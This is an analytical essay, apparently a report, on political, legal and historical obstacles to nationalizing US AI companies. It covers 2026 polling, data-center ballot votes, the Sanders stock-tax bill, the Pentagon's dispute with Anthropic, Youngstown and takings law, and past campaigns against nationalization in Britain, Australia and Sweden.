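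Republicans reacted differently when the idea came from their own president. In a poll taken just after the Intel deal, 83 percent of Republicans favoured federal stakes in subsidized companies that matter to national security, while 51 percent of Democrats opposed them (Washington Times, 2025). Many people seem to judge public ownership partly by who proposes it, so AI companies couldn't rely on Republican voters to object if Trump asked for a larger stake.

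People are less supportive of government ownership in general. Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) found that 56 percent of voters disapproved of significant federal stakes in private companies. A CNBC poll in July 2026, listed by Opinion Today (2026), also found voters wary of government ownership.

Only one of the recent polls asked about full public operation of AI, and it covered only Democratic voters. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports that in September, far more of them supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. Its author commissioned the poll and wants Democratic candidates to campaign for nationalization. He reports that a slight majority supported public railroads but doesn't say whether a majority supported public AI, so many respondents may have been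 undecided.

### Polls on regulation and trust

Support for regulation is much broader and steadier than support for ownership. In the same YouGov sample, 68 percent thought the government needed to regulate AI, but only 19 percent wanted it to own part of AI companies. Because a large share of Americans want regulation without wanting ownership, an advocate who cites a regulation poll as support for nationalization is misusing it. It would also be a misuse to cite the finding in Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that 64 percent considered AI's development too fast.

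The companies' main argument against public ownership is about falling behind China, which many voters don't worry about. Of the six AI dangers Verasight asked about, this one worried the fewest people. A quarter were very concerned about it and 35 percent not at all, whereas 46 percent were very concerned that humans might lose control of AI systems. Voters are more divided over the companies' argument about state power. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* found that 52 percent of voters considered Big Tech a greater threat than big government, while 47 percent thought the reverse.

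Voters also wouldn't give the companies much credit for supporting moderate laws. When Verasight asked about the regulations AI companies had proposed, 43 percent said the companies mainly wanted to benefit themselves, 9 percent said they mainly wanted to protect the public, and a third weren't sure.

### The data center votes

On November 3, 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 measures about data centers. Voters went against the data centers in 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) lists 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio towns banned all data centers, and four more banned those that use over 25 megawatts.

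Voters objected to the amount of water, electricity and land that data centers use, their noise, and the strain they put on the local grid. They also objected to subsidizing them with public money. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that a Texas sales tax exemption for data centers will cost the state almost $3.3 billion. A local organizer told her that rural Texans had noticed that the politicians closing schools were also subsidizing data centers.

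A measure usually reaches the ballot only where people are already upset, so these places were not a random sample. But opposition extended well beyond them. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of Americans opposed a new data center in their area and 21 percent supported one. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building more.

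None of the reported measures concerned who should own AI companies. People who object to a noisy data center near their homes would probably object just as much if the Treasury owned half of it. A nationalized AI industry would also need data centers, and its managers would face the same voters. The results matter for nationalization mainly because they showed politicians that opposing the industry can be politically safe, at least locally. Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his winning Senate campaign in Ohio, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said after the election that technology executives should expect many subpoenas.

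### Whether the companies' warnings invite nationalization

Alex Karp, the CEO of Palantir, thinks AI companies are bringing nationalization on themselves. At a conference held by Andreessen Horowitz in March 2026, he argued that the industry can't expect to stay private if it tells people it will take every white-collar job and also refuses the military's terms. *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Karp predicted a "horseshoe effect", in which the left and right agree only on taking over the technology companies.

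By June he was also complaining about companies that blamed AI for layoffs they had made for other reasons, sometimes to please investors. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that a company that does this "might as well just go sign up for Bernie Sanders' manifesto". David Sacks likewise blames the job forecasts for the appeal of Sanders's proposed half share. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear about AI to get regulation that would suit it.

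Advocates of public ownership use the companies' words in the way Karp fears. Ben Burgis bases his case for nationalization on executives' predictions about jobs, and Spencer Ackerman bases his on an Anthropic researcher's estimate of extinction risk. The Verasight poll also fits Karp's account. Seventy-two percent of respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but 63 percent said AI companies had so far made no difference to their own finances. Their fear is mostly about the future, so forecasts probably contributed to it. Respondents may also have seen other people lose work. Lichtenberg reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about a fifth from its 2024 peak.

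Karp has a business interest in the military part of his argument. Palantir builds Anthropic's Claude and other companies' models into the software it sells to the armed forces, so a laboratory that refuses the Pentagon's terms can disrupt Palantir's contracts. Events have only partly supported his argument. Anthropic's refusal did lead officials to threaten to force it to comply, but the Sanders bill would take half of OpenAI's stock even though OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's work.

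A more basic problem with the advice to say less about job losses and catastrophe is that the warnings may be true. Workers need time to retrain and legislators need time to prepare, and the people building the technology often see its effects first. An executive who expected mass unemployment and kept quiet to protect the company's share price would be deceiving the people with most to lose. If a company stayed silent and internal documents showed after a disaster that it had expected one, demands for a takeover would probably be much stronger than any that a warning could have provoked.

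However, an executive can be honest without making dramatic forecasts on thin evidence, and blaming AI for unrelated layoffs is dishonest. Karp's advice is sound on both points. A company also can't easily tell investors that its product will replace much of the workforce while assuring voters that it won't, because both groups read the same news.

### Where the companies' interests part

The companies disagree most openly about regulation, and the two camps that Stan describes spent much of 2026 opposing each other through super PACs. The division isn't complete, since Anthropic and OpenAI both asked Congress for more safeguards in the week Sanders announced his plan.

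Military work divides AI companies differently, because one company can take work that another refuses. Anthropic's chief executive would not let the Pentagon use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". Officials then threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed an agreement with OpenAI for classified work. A government that can replace one laboratory with another has little reason to own either, but it can put more pressure on each.

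Open models, whose weights anyone can download, divide companies that sell AI from companies that build on it. A laboratory that charges for access to its model loses customers to a free one. In July 2026 the new Little Tech Association, which has about 200 members including Yelp and the start-up investor Y Combinator, urged the government not to ban access to Chinese open models. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that 71 percent of respondents agreed with that statement in a YouGov poll the group commissioned. Most small companies would fall below the Sanders bill's threshold of $200 million in annual AI receipts and might not mind if larger rivals had to pay. Consolidating all frontier work under one supervisor would threaten them more. Officials can't supervise a model that anyone can download and modify, so they would have reason to restrict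 strong open models.

A merger would also produce winners and losers among the frontier companies. Suppose three laboratories worth $900 billion, $400 billion and $200 billion merged into a project worth the same total. If their owners received equal shares, each group would hold $500 billion. The leader's owners would lose $400 billion, while the weakest laboratory's owners would gain $300 billion. Shares in proportion to current value would avoid this transfer, but the leader would still give up its chance to pull further ahead. A struggling laboratory might therefore support a merger that the leader would fight. Nvidia would have reason to side with the leader, because a single large buyer could bargain down the price of chips.

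OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Supporters of a merger could quote this promise, although it covered voluntary help and not a government takeover.

### Divisions between the companies and their staff

The companies can't count on their own staff either. The extinction estimate that Ackerman uses against the industry came from Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic.

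Employees who share that fear may still oppose nationalization. They may trust a government project no more than a private one, and many own stock that the Sanders bill would dilute. But their fears could still hurt the companies in a fight over ownership, because executives would have to persuade Congress that private managers can handle the technology, and opponents could call the companies' own engineers to testify. OpenAI's staff have already changed one political decision by pressing Greg Brockman not to make a second large donation to Leading the Future.

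Employees could also slow a takeover after it became law. The government can buy shares and computers, but it can't compel researchers to stay, so their willingness to work for the state would affect whether nationalization was worth attempting.

### Whether a takeover threat would unite them

Rivals unite most easily against a threat that would hurt them all and give none an advantage. The Sanders bill comes close to this, because it would take the same share from every large AI company at once. Anthropic and OpenAI could oppose it together while still arguing about safety tests, and chip designers and cloud companies would have the same reason to join them. But they might disagree about what to offer instead. No other laboratory publicly joined OpenAI's plan for 5 percent stakes, although Sanders had just proposed taking 50 percent.

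If the government acts against only one company, its rivals could gain its customers, its contracts and some of its researchers, and might hope that officials would stop there. They would also have to consider that the government could later use the same power against them. In the Pentagon dispute, the immediate gain was large enough for OpenAI to sign its own agreement. An administration that wanted to avoid a united industry would therefore do better to deal with the companies one at a time.

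## Government action that does not wait for Congress

A president can act against one AI company at a time without asking Congress for a new law. The same veto points that help companies stop a bill then make the president's action hard to reverse. An order takes effect when the president signs it, and Congress can normally cancel it only by passing a law, which the president can veto. The votes of 34 of the 100 senators are enough to sustain that veto. A committee chair who could have blocked a nationalization bill for years can do little about an order except hold hearings and try to cut off funding.

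President Trump has widely used his freedom to act without waiting for Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reports that he told defence contractors to stop buying back stock and to limit their chief executives' pay, and that the government became the largest shareholder of Intel and MP Materials.

### What existing law allows

| Power | What officials can do | Where it stops |
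|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, direct where scarce materials and services go, lend money | No power to take shares, appoint managers or collect profits |
| Export controls | Require a licence before a company sends technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States | No say in how the company is run and no claim on its profits |
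| Procurement rules | Choose suppliers, set contract terms, exclude a company as a supply-chain risk | No power over the company's sales to private customers |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. The act's remaining powers work best when a factory already makes the product the government wants. An order for an AI model without its usual restrictions might count as a demand for a different product, which the act less clearly covers.

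Export controls can do more immediate damage, because a company that can't tell which of its users are foreign may have to switch a model off for everyone. Officials can also combine these powers. A company facing both lost contracts and export limits might agree to give up shares the government has no legal authority to demand.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025 as a contract negotiation over putting the company's model, Claude, on a new internal platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic at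 a meeting on February 24, 2026, that it had three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei kept negotiating by email and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On February 26 he publicly refused the demand.

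The next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI told CNBC that the Pentagon shouldn't be threatening companies with the act and that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*). At the time, he was also negotiating OpenAI's own agreement for classified work.

Hegseth chose the designation, so no court ruled on whether the act could have forced Anthropic to comply. He may have doubted that the act could. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, and Altman's talks gave it less reason to compel Anthropic.

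### The supply-chain designation

On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The ban could have forced Amazon, Google and Nvidia to sell their stakes in Anthropic (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "attempted corporate murder".

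OpenAI had defended Anthropic's position that morning, but that same night it announced its own Pentagon agreement and took over some of Anthropic's business. Altman said the agreement contained the two limits Anthropic had wanted, although OpenAI had accepted the phrase "any lawful purpose". He also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

The talks continued after Hegseth formally signed the designation on March 3. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, sent Amodei new contract language the next morning and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides didn't reach an agreement. On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws and one of them requires all challenges to go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

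The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 outside briefs supporting the company and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Neither OpenAI nor Google filed a brief in that court in its own name.

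In the California case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in the spring, and on April 3 the agency that buys for the civilian government restored Anthropic's products, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The government also conceded that military contractors could use Claude in work outside their military contracts, which removed the part of Hegseth's announcement that most threatened the company.

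On August 27 Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them. She also found that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic responded that it was still focused on "working productively with the government", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The Washington court was less sympathetic. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled two to one against Anthropic.

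The wording of the two laws helps explain the opposite results. The law Lin applied concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one the D.C. Circuit applied covers manipulation by "any person". The courts also read the facts differently. The D.C. Circuit majority stressed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

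The majority read the law as concerned with "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that had supported the company. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover only deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that the ruling would reach any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable. If she is right, a company that sells to the Pentagon still owns its model but risks exclusion whenever it sets conditions on the model's use, which is close to soft nationalization.

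On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

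Anthropic's lawsuits limited the damage, and its technology probably helped too. In April it announced Mythos, a model for finding and fixing weaknesses in software, and briefed officials on it before the release. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos that month, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on April 17. Agencies that wanted the model had a reason to ignore the dispute. This is the structural power Lindblom described, although it didn't win back the Pentagon.

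### The export control order of June 12

On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline for everyone. Roytburg reports that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. Dozens of security executives signed a letter organized by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They argued that any model able to write secure code can also find flaws in code, so withdrawing it hurts defenders as well as attackers.

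Other AI companies had little reason to help. Amazon's researchers had reportedly prompted the order, which did not apply to OpenAI. One analyst expected OpenAI to become more cautious about its own releases. Hegseth treated the order as proof that he had been right to exclude Anthropic, and the Pentagon announced it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other models.

The models returned on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic's technical arguments, customer complaints or a private concession could each have caused this, and the timing doesn't show which did.

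The Sanders bill is based on a proposal by law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for a tax paid in stock. Writing for the LPE Project, they argue that AI companies should prefer a public stake set by law, because a law is predictable, unlike orders such as this one. The companies are unlikely to agree. Losing two products for 19 days is expensive, but under the bill shareholders would permanently lose half their stock, and the Commerce Department could still issue another order.

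### The steel seizure of 1952

In 1952 President Truman took over most of the steel industry without asking Congress, and the companies defeated him in eight weeks. The United States was fighting in Korea, and the government controlled wages and prices. A federal board recommended a raise for steelworkers, but the steel companies refused to pay it unless they could raise prices by more than officials would allow. The union called a strike for April 9. A few hours before it was to begin, Truman announced the seizure on radio and television. His order directed the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running.

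Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government, and shareholders kept their stock. Truman reported the seizure to Congress and invited it to act, but Congress neither approved nor ended the seizure.

The companies' lawyers were at a judge's home within an hour of Truman's speech. The next evening Clarence Randall, the president of Inland Steel, replied in a national broadcast. He said that Truman had no legal right to the mills and was returning a political favor to the union. The industry repeated its case in full-page newspaper advertisements.

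Truman and his lawyers made that argument easier to believe. When a reporter asked whether he could also seize newspapers and radio stations, Truman didn't rule it out. A government lawyer then told District Judge David Pine that the courts could not limit the president's power in an emergency. Pine ruled for the companies on April 29.

The Supreme Court agreed on June 2, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found that no statute authorized this seizure. He also wrote that the president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property at home to settle a labour dispute, and that making laws was a job for Congress. The dissenters replied that earlier presidents had seized property in emergencies and that a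 steel shortage would endanger troops in Korea.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the majority but wrote a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on more than Black's. He divided presidential actions into three categories:

1. When Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events.
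3. When the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with labor disputes and Truman had not used them.

It is hard to tell how much the broadcasts and advertisements mattered. William Rehnquist, who was Jackson's law clerk that year and later became chief justice, wrote in *The Supreme Court: How It Was, How It Is* (1987) that public opinion had turned against the government and considerably influenced the Court. He was well placed to judge, but Truman's answer about newspapers and the government's argument before Pine had also made the public suspicious of Truman.

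### What Congress's approval would change

If Congress had approved the steel seizure, it would have fallen into Jackson's first category, and the companies could probably have argued only about payment. Likewise, a short law letting the president take over an AI laboratory, perhaps passed in the week after a disaster, would remove the argument the steel companies used to defeat Truman. *Youngstown* therefore protects AI companies only from a president acting alone, and that protection lasts only as long as they can keep Congress from passing such a law.

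A government lawyer would look first for an existing law. One provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a military order for articles or materials. Its wording suits factories better than software, and Truman's lawyers conceded that he had not met its conditions. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was also about whether Congress had already granted the power the government used. The majority read the procurement law as giving Hegseth that power, while Henderson read it as not authorizing what he did.

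A rejected bill can also weaken a president's case in court. In 1947 Congress considered letting the president seize plants to prevent strikes and decided against it, which later counted against Truman in court. If Congress voted down the Sanders bill, an AI company could cite the vote against a president who later tried to take its stock by order. A bill that died in committee would help the company less, and modern judges are often reluctant to read much into any failed bill.

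### Compensation and the Sanders bill

Even with Congress's approval, the government would have to pay. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. An owner can't refuse to sell but normally receives the market price. At Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion, half the company would cost about $750 billion, more than a tenth of annual federal spending. Only Congress can provide that money, and Justice William Douglas argued in the steel case that this alone prevented Truman from seizing the mills lawfully.

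Temporary control can be much cheaper. During the Second World War, the government took over coal mines to end a strike. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the government owed one mine's owner compensation. The award was a little over $2,000, because the mine had kept operating much as before. A government that ran an AI laboratory for a few months and left the revenue with its shareholders might not owe much.

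The Sanders bill offers no compensation. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2026) argues that this makes it unconstitutional. Stock is private property, he writes, and taking half of it is confiscation, just as taking half of someone's house would be.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) supports him. A federal programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year. The Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers kept a claim on some of the money from later sales.

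The best reply is that the bill imposes a tax. Congress may tax companies without compensating them, and the Supreme Court has said since 1916 that a tax violates the Fifth Amendment only if it is so arbitrary that it is really confiscation. In the 1950s, large companies paid 52 percent of their profits in federal tax, and a permanent tax at that rate costs shareholders about as much as losing half their stock. The bill also would not require shareholders to give up any existing shares.

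Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that a tax need not be paid in cash, citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Court distinguished it in the raisin case on the ground that wild oysters had originally belonged to the state.

The voting rights are the hardest part of the bill to defend as a tax. A cash tax could raise the same money, but it would not give the government half the votes and seats on the board. The more Senator Sanders presents his bill as a way to control the companies, the more easily they can argue that the tax is a seizure. He would also have to show that it is not a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call their version an excise, a tax on an activity, but a court could rule that a tax measured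 by a company's entire stock is a tax on property.

### Seizing only the controlling shares

A government that had to pay compensation might save money by taking less than the whole company. Keith Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Buying them all would cost $200 million, but the government could get control by buying 51 percent for $102 million. If a few special shares carried most of the votes, the government could take only those.

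Porcaro points out that Anthropic has two such shares, one held by its trust and one by the founders' company. Together they give control of Anthropic but no claim on its profits. He thinks the government might be able to take both for far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was then seeking.

American courts generally base compensation on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. This helps Porcaro's argument, because the trust would lose no income. He still doesn't expect a price of zero, since control is worth something. If a court decided that a buyer would pay 3 percent of a $1.5 trillion company's value for control, the government would owe $45 billion, compared with about $750 billion for half of the ordinary stock.

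Other shareholders would sue, and they would have a stronger case if the government shut the company down than if it ran the business much as before. Their claim would be weaker than usual because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and because its prospectus warns that the trust may act against investors' interests. The founders are in a better position because they could ask the government to pay for any fall in the value of their ordinary shares, as it normally does for the land an owner has left when it takes part of a piece of land.

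Porcaro himself calls the method novel and expects a court might be sceptical of it. A president acting alone would also face the argument that defeated Truman. Even if the seizure were lawful, engineers could leave and investors could stop buying new stock, so the government might gain control cheaply but then have to finance the company itself.

Porcaro notes that other AI companies have similar weaknesses. OpenAI's nonprofit parent owns 26 percent of the company but appoints its whole board, and Mark Zuckerberg has 61 percent of Meta's votes with about 13 percent of its stock. A company could make itself more expensive to seize by giving every share an equal vote, but its founders would have to give up the control they were trying to protect.

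## Industries that defeated nationalization through public campaigns

Giving every share an equal vote would make an AI company more expensive to seize, but it wouldn't change the mind of an elected government that wanted to own it. British sugar refiners, Australian banks and Swedish employers all faced such governments in the twentieth century. They took their case to voters, and their companies stayed private. Because the owners won each time, we can't use these cases to estimate how often such campaigns succeed, but we can use them to see how the campaigns worked and how hard it is to prove that they kept the companies private.

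### British sugar and Mr Cube

By early 1949, Britain's Labour government had nationalized coal, the railways and electricity. That April, the party's *Labour Believes in Britain* proposed nationalizing sugar, the meat trade and cold storage too, according to The National Archives. These takeovers were planned for after the next election, due by the summer of 1950, so Tate & Lyle, which refined most of the country's sugar, had about a year to fight the proposal.

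Tate & Lyle used its sugar cartons to campaign against nationalization. Time reported in August 1949 that the company sold two million cartons a day, enough for each British household to get about one a week, and had been printing slogans such as "Tate, Not State" on them for two months. It then added Mr Cube, a cartoon sugar lump with a face and thin limbs. Time's *Tate v. State* credits the character to Roy Hudson, a former newspaperman and expert in psychological warfare, while *Tate & Lyle's Mr. Cube* (2013) names Bobby St John Cooper as the artist. Mr Cube also appeared on delivery trucks and free ration-book holders, and shopkeepers handed out millions of leaflets.

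Britain still rationed sugar, so shoppers who disliked the slogans could do little to avoid them. Hansard (1949), the official record of Parliament, includes a July complaint that political messages on rationed packets were causing unrest among the trade unionists who distributed them. The Ministry of Food said it had no power to intervene.

Tate & Lyle had professional help from Aims of Industry, which businessmen had set up during the war to promote free enterprise. Aims of Industry took part from the start, according to Chalmin's history of the company. It also worked for cement, steel and trucking companies, according to the conference paper *Aims of Industry*, so it could use what it learned from one threatened industry to help another. Tate & Lyle was allied with the Conservatives. Its president, Lord Lyle, was a former Conservative MP and a close friend of the party's leader, Winston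 Churchill.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for what the campaign cost. Lock (2020), a reprint of a 1951 article from a socialist magazine, quotes a company cartoon that put "overheads and special expenses" at £1,770,000, but self-defence was only one part of that total. Slogans on cartons that the company had to print anyway would have cost very little. Taxpayers also bore some of the expense, because the company could deduct the cost from its taxable profit after tax commissioners decided that the campaign was wholly for trade purposes (Hansard, 1951). The Inland Revenue appealed, but the House of Lords found for the company in 1954.

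British law limits what candidates may spend, and politicians argued over whether the limits covered this kind of campaign. In December 1949 one MP asked the government to count the money as an election expense of the candidates opposing it (Hansard, 1949). A letter to The Spectator's *Propaganda and the Election* page called for Parliament to clarify the law. In 1952, in a case about a mining company's newspaper advertisement, a court ruled that general political advertising did not count towards the limits.

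Labour's majority fell from 146 seats to six at the February 1950 election. This was the decisive event for sugar, because a few absent MPs could now defeat the government, leaving it too weak to force through a disputed takeover. In March 1951, Lord Lyle told Tate & Lyle's shareholders that the company, with Mr Cube's help, had won "the first round". Labour's manifesto for the October 1951 election no longer named sugar, and the Conservatives won that election with a majority of 17.

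Historians disagree about how much Mr Cube contributed to Labour's defeat. David Kynaston, quoted in *Tate & Lyle's Mr. Cube*, calls the campaign "astonishingly effective" and says the government could not counter it. The Marxist scholar Ralph Miliband blamed the defeat on business propaganda, including Tate & Lyle's. Crowcroft and Theakston (2013), in *The fall of the Attlee Government, 1951*, find none of the usual explanations convincing on its own. They point out that the Conservatives led in the opinion polls for most of the time from the second half of 1947, about two years before Mr Cube existed. Voters were tired of shortages, and new constituency boundaries gave the Conservatives an advantage of about 35 seats. Labour might have won by 40 or 50 seats if it had held the election after petrol rationing ended in May 1950.

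The election results were so narrow that it is almost impossible to settle whether the cartoon campaign affected them. In 1951 Labour won more votes than the Conservatives but lost office on an average swing of 0.9 percent, equivalent to fewer than one voter in a hundred changing sides. A cartoon could have persuaded that many people without polls detecting it, but so could the price of meat. A comparison with steel is more informative. The steel companies also campaigned, but Parliament had passed the law nationalizing them before the 1950 election, and the government took them over in February 1951. Tate & Lyle probably benefited at least as much from timing as from its cartoon sugar lump.

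### Australian banks

Ben Chifley's Labor government in Australia first tried a smaller measure than nationalization, a 1945 law that required state and local governments to use the publicly owned Commonwealth Bank. The High Court struck it down on August 13, 1947. Three days later, after a cabinet meeting, Chifley announced that he would nationalize the private banks. Otago Daily Times' *Australian Banking* (1947), an editorial from that week, concluded that the ruling had driven him to it. Many in his party also blamed the banks for prolonging the Great Depression by restricting credit.

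Labor controlled both houses of parliament and didn't have to face an election for two years, so the banks had no way to stop the nationalization bill in parliament. According to a history by Bob Crawshaw, reviewed in *Ben Chifley versus the banks* (Mills, 2025), eight general managers met within days and agreed to make Labor drop the plan, hold a referendum on it, or suffer for it at the next election. They hired barristers and advertising men, and decided that the Sydney banks would talk about totalitarianism and the constitution while the Melbourne banks warned about jobs, families and farmers.

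The banks' greatest strength was their nationwide presence. They had 2,500 branches, 20,000 employees, 1.5 million customers and 70,000 shareholders. The average branch therefore had eight employees who could speak to local customers in person. The Inverell Times' *Australia once voted to save the banks now the game has changed* describes how the banks encouraged staff to become political activists on evenings and weekends.

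Many bank employees had their own reasons to join the campaign. Chifley promised to protect their jobs and pay, but one critic replied that a single state bank would not need six branch managers in the same country town. According to Allens, the law firm that acted for the Bank of New South Wales, opponents held over a thousand protests, and more than half a million people, about one Australian in 15, signed petitions.

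The opposition leader, Robert Menzies, had lost the 1946 election and badly needed a cause. He told a Melbourne crowd that nationalizing the banks would be like Hitler raising a swastika over Westminster. His Liberal Party raised unprecedented sums from company boardrooms in Australia and London, while Labor organized picnics and bingo nights and sold its supporters "Chifley stamps" for a shilling a week. The total cost is unknown, but the Inverell Times says the banks spent "untold millions".

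Labor began losing long before the national election. In Victoria the upper house, whose president was also vice-chairman of the National Bank, refused to fund the state's Labor government, accusing it of failing to protect Victoria from industrial anarchy and the destruction of private banking. This forced an election barely three months after Chifley's announcement. Labor lost heavily, although a state government had no power to nationalize the banks or save them. Bank staff then campaigned prominently in New South Wales by-elections, where Labor lost two Sydney seats. In May 1948 every state voted no in a federal referendum on price and rent controls.

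Parliament passed the Banking Act in November 1947, and the banks sued before the government could use it. The High Court declared the Act invalid on August 11, 1948. According to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Bank Nationalisation Case*, the main reason was that a state monopoly would violate section 92 of the constitution, which guarantees free trade between the states. In July 1949 the Privy Council in London, then Australia's final court of appeal, rejected the government's appeal.

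The courts had already blocked the bank takeover by the time Labor lost the federal election in December 1949. If the judges had ruled for Chifley in August 1948, he would have had 16 months to absorb the banks before he faced the voters, and Menzies would then have had to break up a working state bank. The voters removed a government that might have tried again by another route, and the Liberals and their allies then governed for 23 years.

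Even after the courts had blocked bank nationalization, the issue gave Menzies's coalition something to rally around as it organized for the 1949 election, according to the National Museum of Australia. The anniversary article *Bank Nationalisation Bill* assigns the issue a major role in Labor's defeat. Other sources give more weight to different causes. Honest History's *Ben Chifley's botched attempt to nationalise Australia's banks* (2017) lists petrol rationing and continuing wartime controls, and the National Archives of Australia adds that the Cold War exposed Labor to accusations of sympathy with communism.

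Victoria's election is probably the best evidence that the campaign changed votes, because it came so soon after the announcement and the upper house had made banking an election issue. But the upper house had also complained about industrial anarchy, which could also explain the result.

Chifley also made the banks' campaign easier. He announced the plan without a draft law, an inquiry or any explanation of how he would protect staff and depositors. The New Daily (2017) calls the policy "under-explained and feebly defended", and Labour History Canberra's *Chifley versus the banks* (2017) calls it a case study in how not to make public policy. If these criticisms are right, a better-prepared government might have survived the same campaign. Senator Sanders has published a full bill, so he has already explained more than Chifley did.

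American companies could not win in court the way the banks did. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states and has nothing like section 92 to protect private businesses from that power. The Takings Clause requires the government to pay for property it takes, but Chifley's law already provided for the government to buy the banks, so an American court might well have upheld it.

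### Swedish wage-earner funds

The Swedish plan began as a response to a wage problem. Trade unions there negotiated similar pay across whole industries, so the most productive companies paid less than they could afford and kept large profits. Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the Trade Union Confederation, wanted workers as a group to receive part of this wealth. He also wanted to change who controlled industry, and told a union magazine in 1975 that the aim was to deprive "the old capital owners" of the power that ownership gave them.

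Under Meidner's plan, every company above a certain size would issue new shares each year worth 10 to 20 percent of its profits and give them to union-controlled funds. A leading newspaper ran the headline "Revolution in Sweden" when he first published the idea, and the confederation's congress adopted the plan in 1976.

The confederation and its allies in the Social Democratic Party weakened the plan several times over the next seven years.

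| Version | Who would pay | How the funds would get shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Companies with more than 50 or 100 employees | Companies issue new shares to the funds every year |
| 1978 | Companies with more than 500 employees | The same |
| 1981 | All companies | The funds buy shares at market prices, using a payroll charge and a tax on profits |
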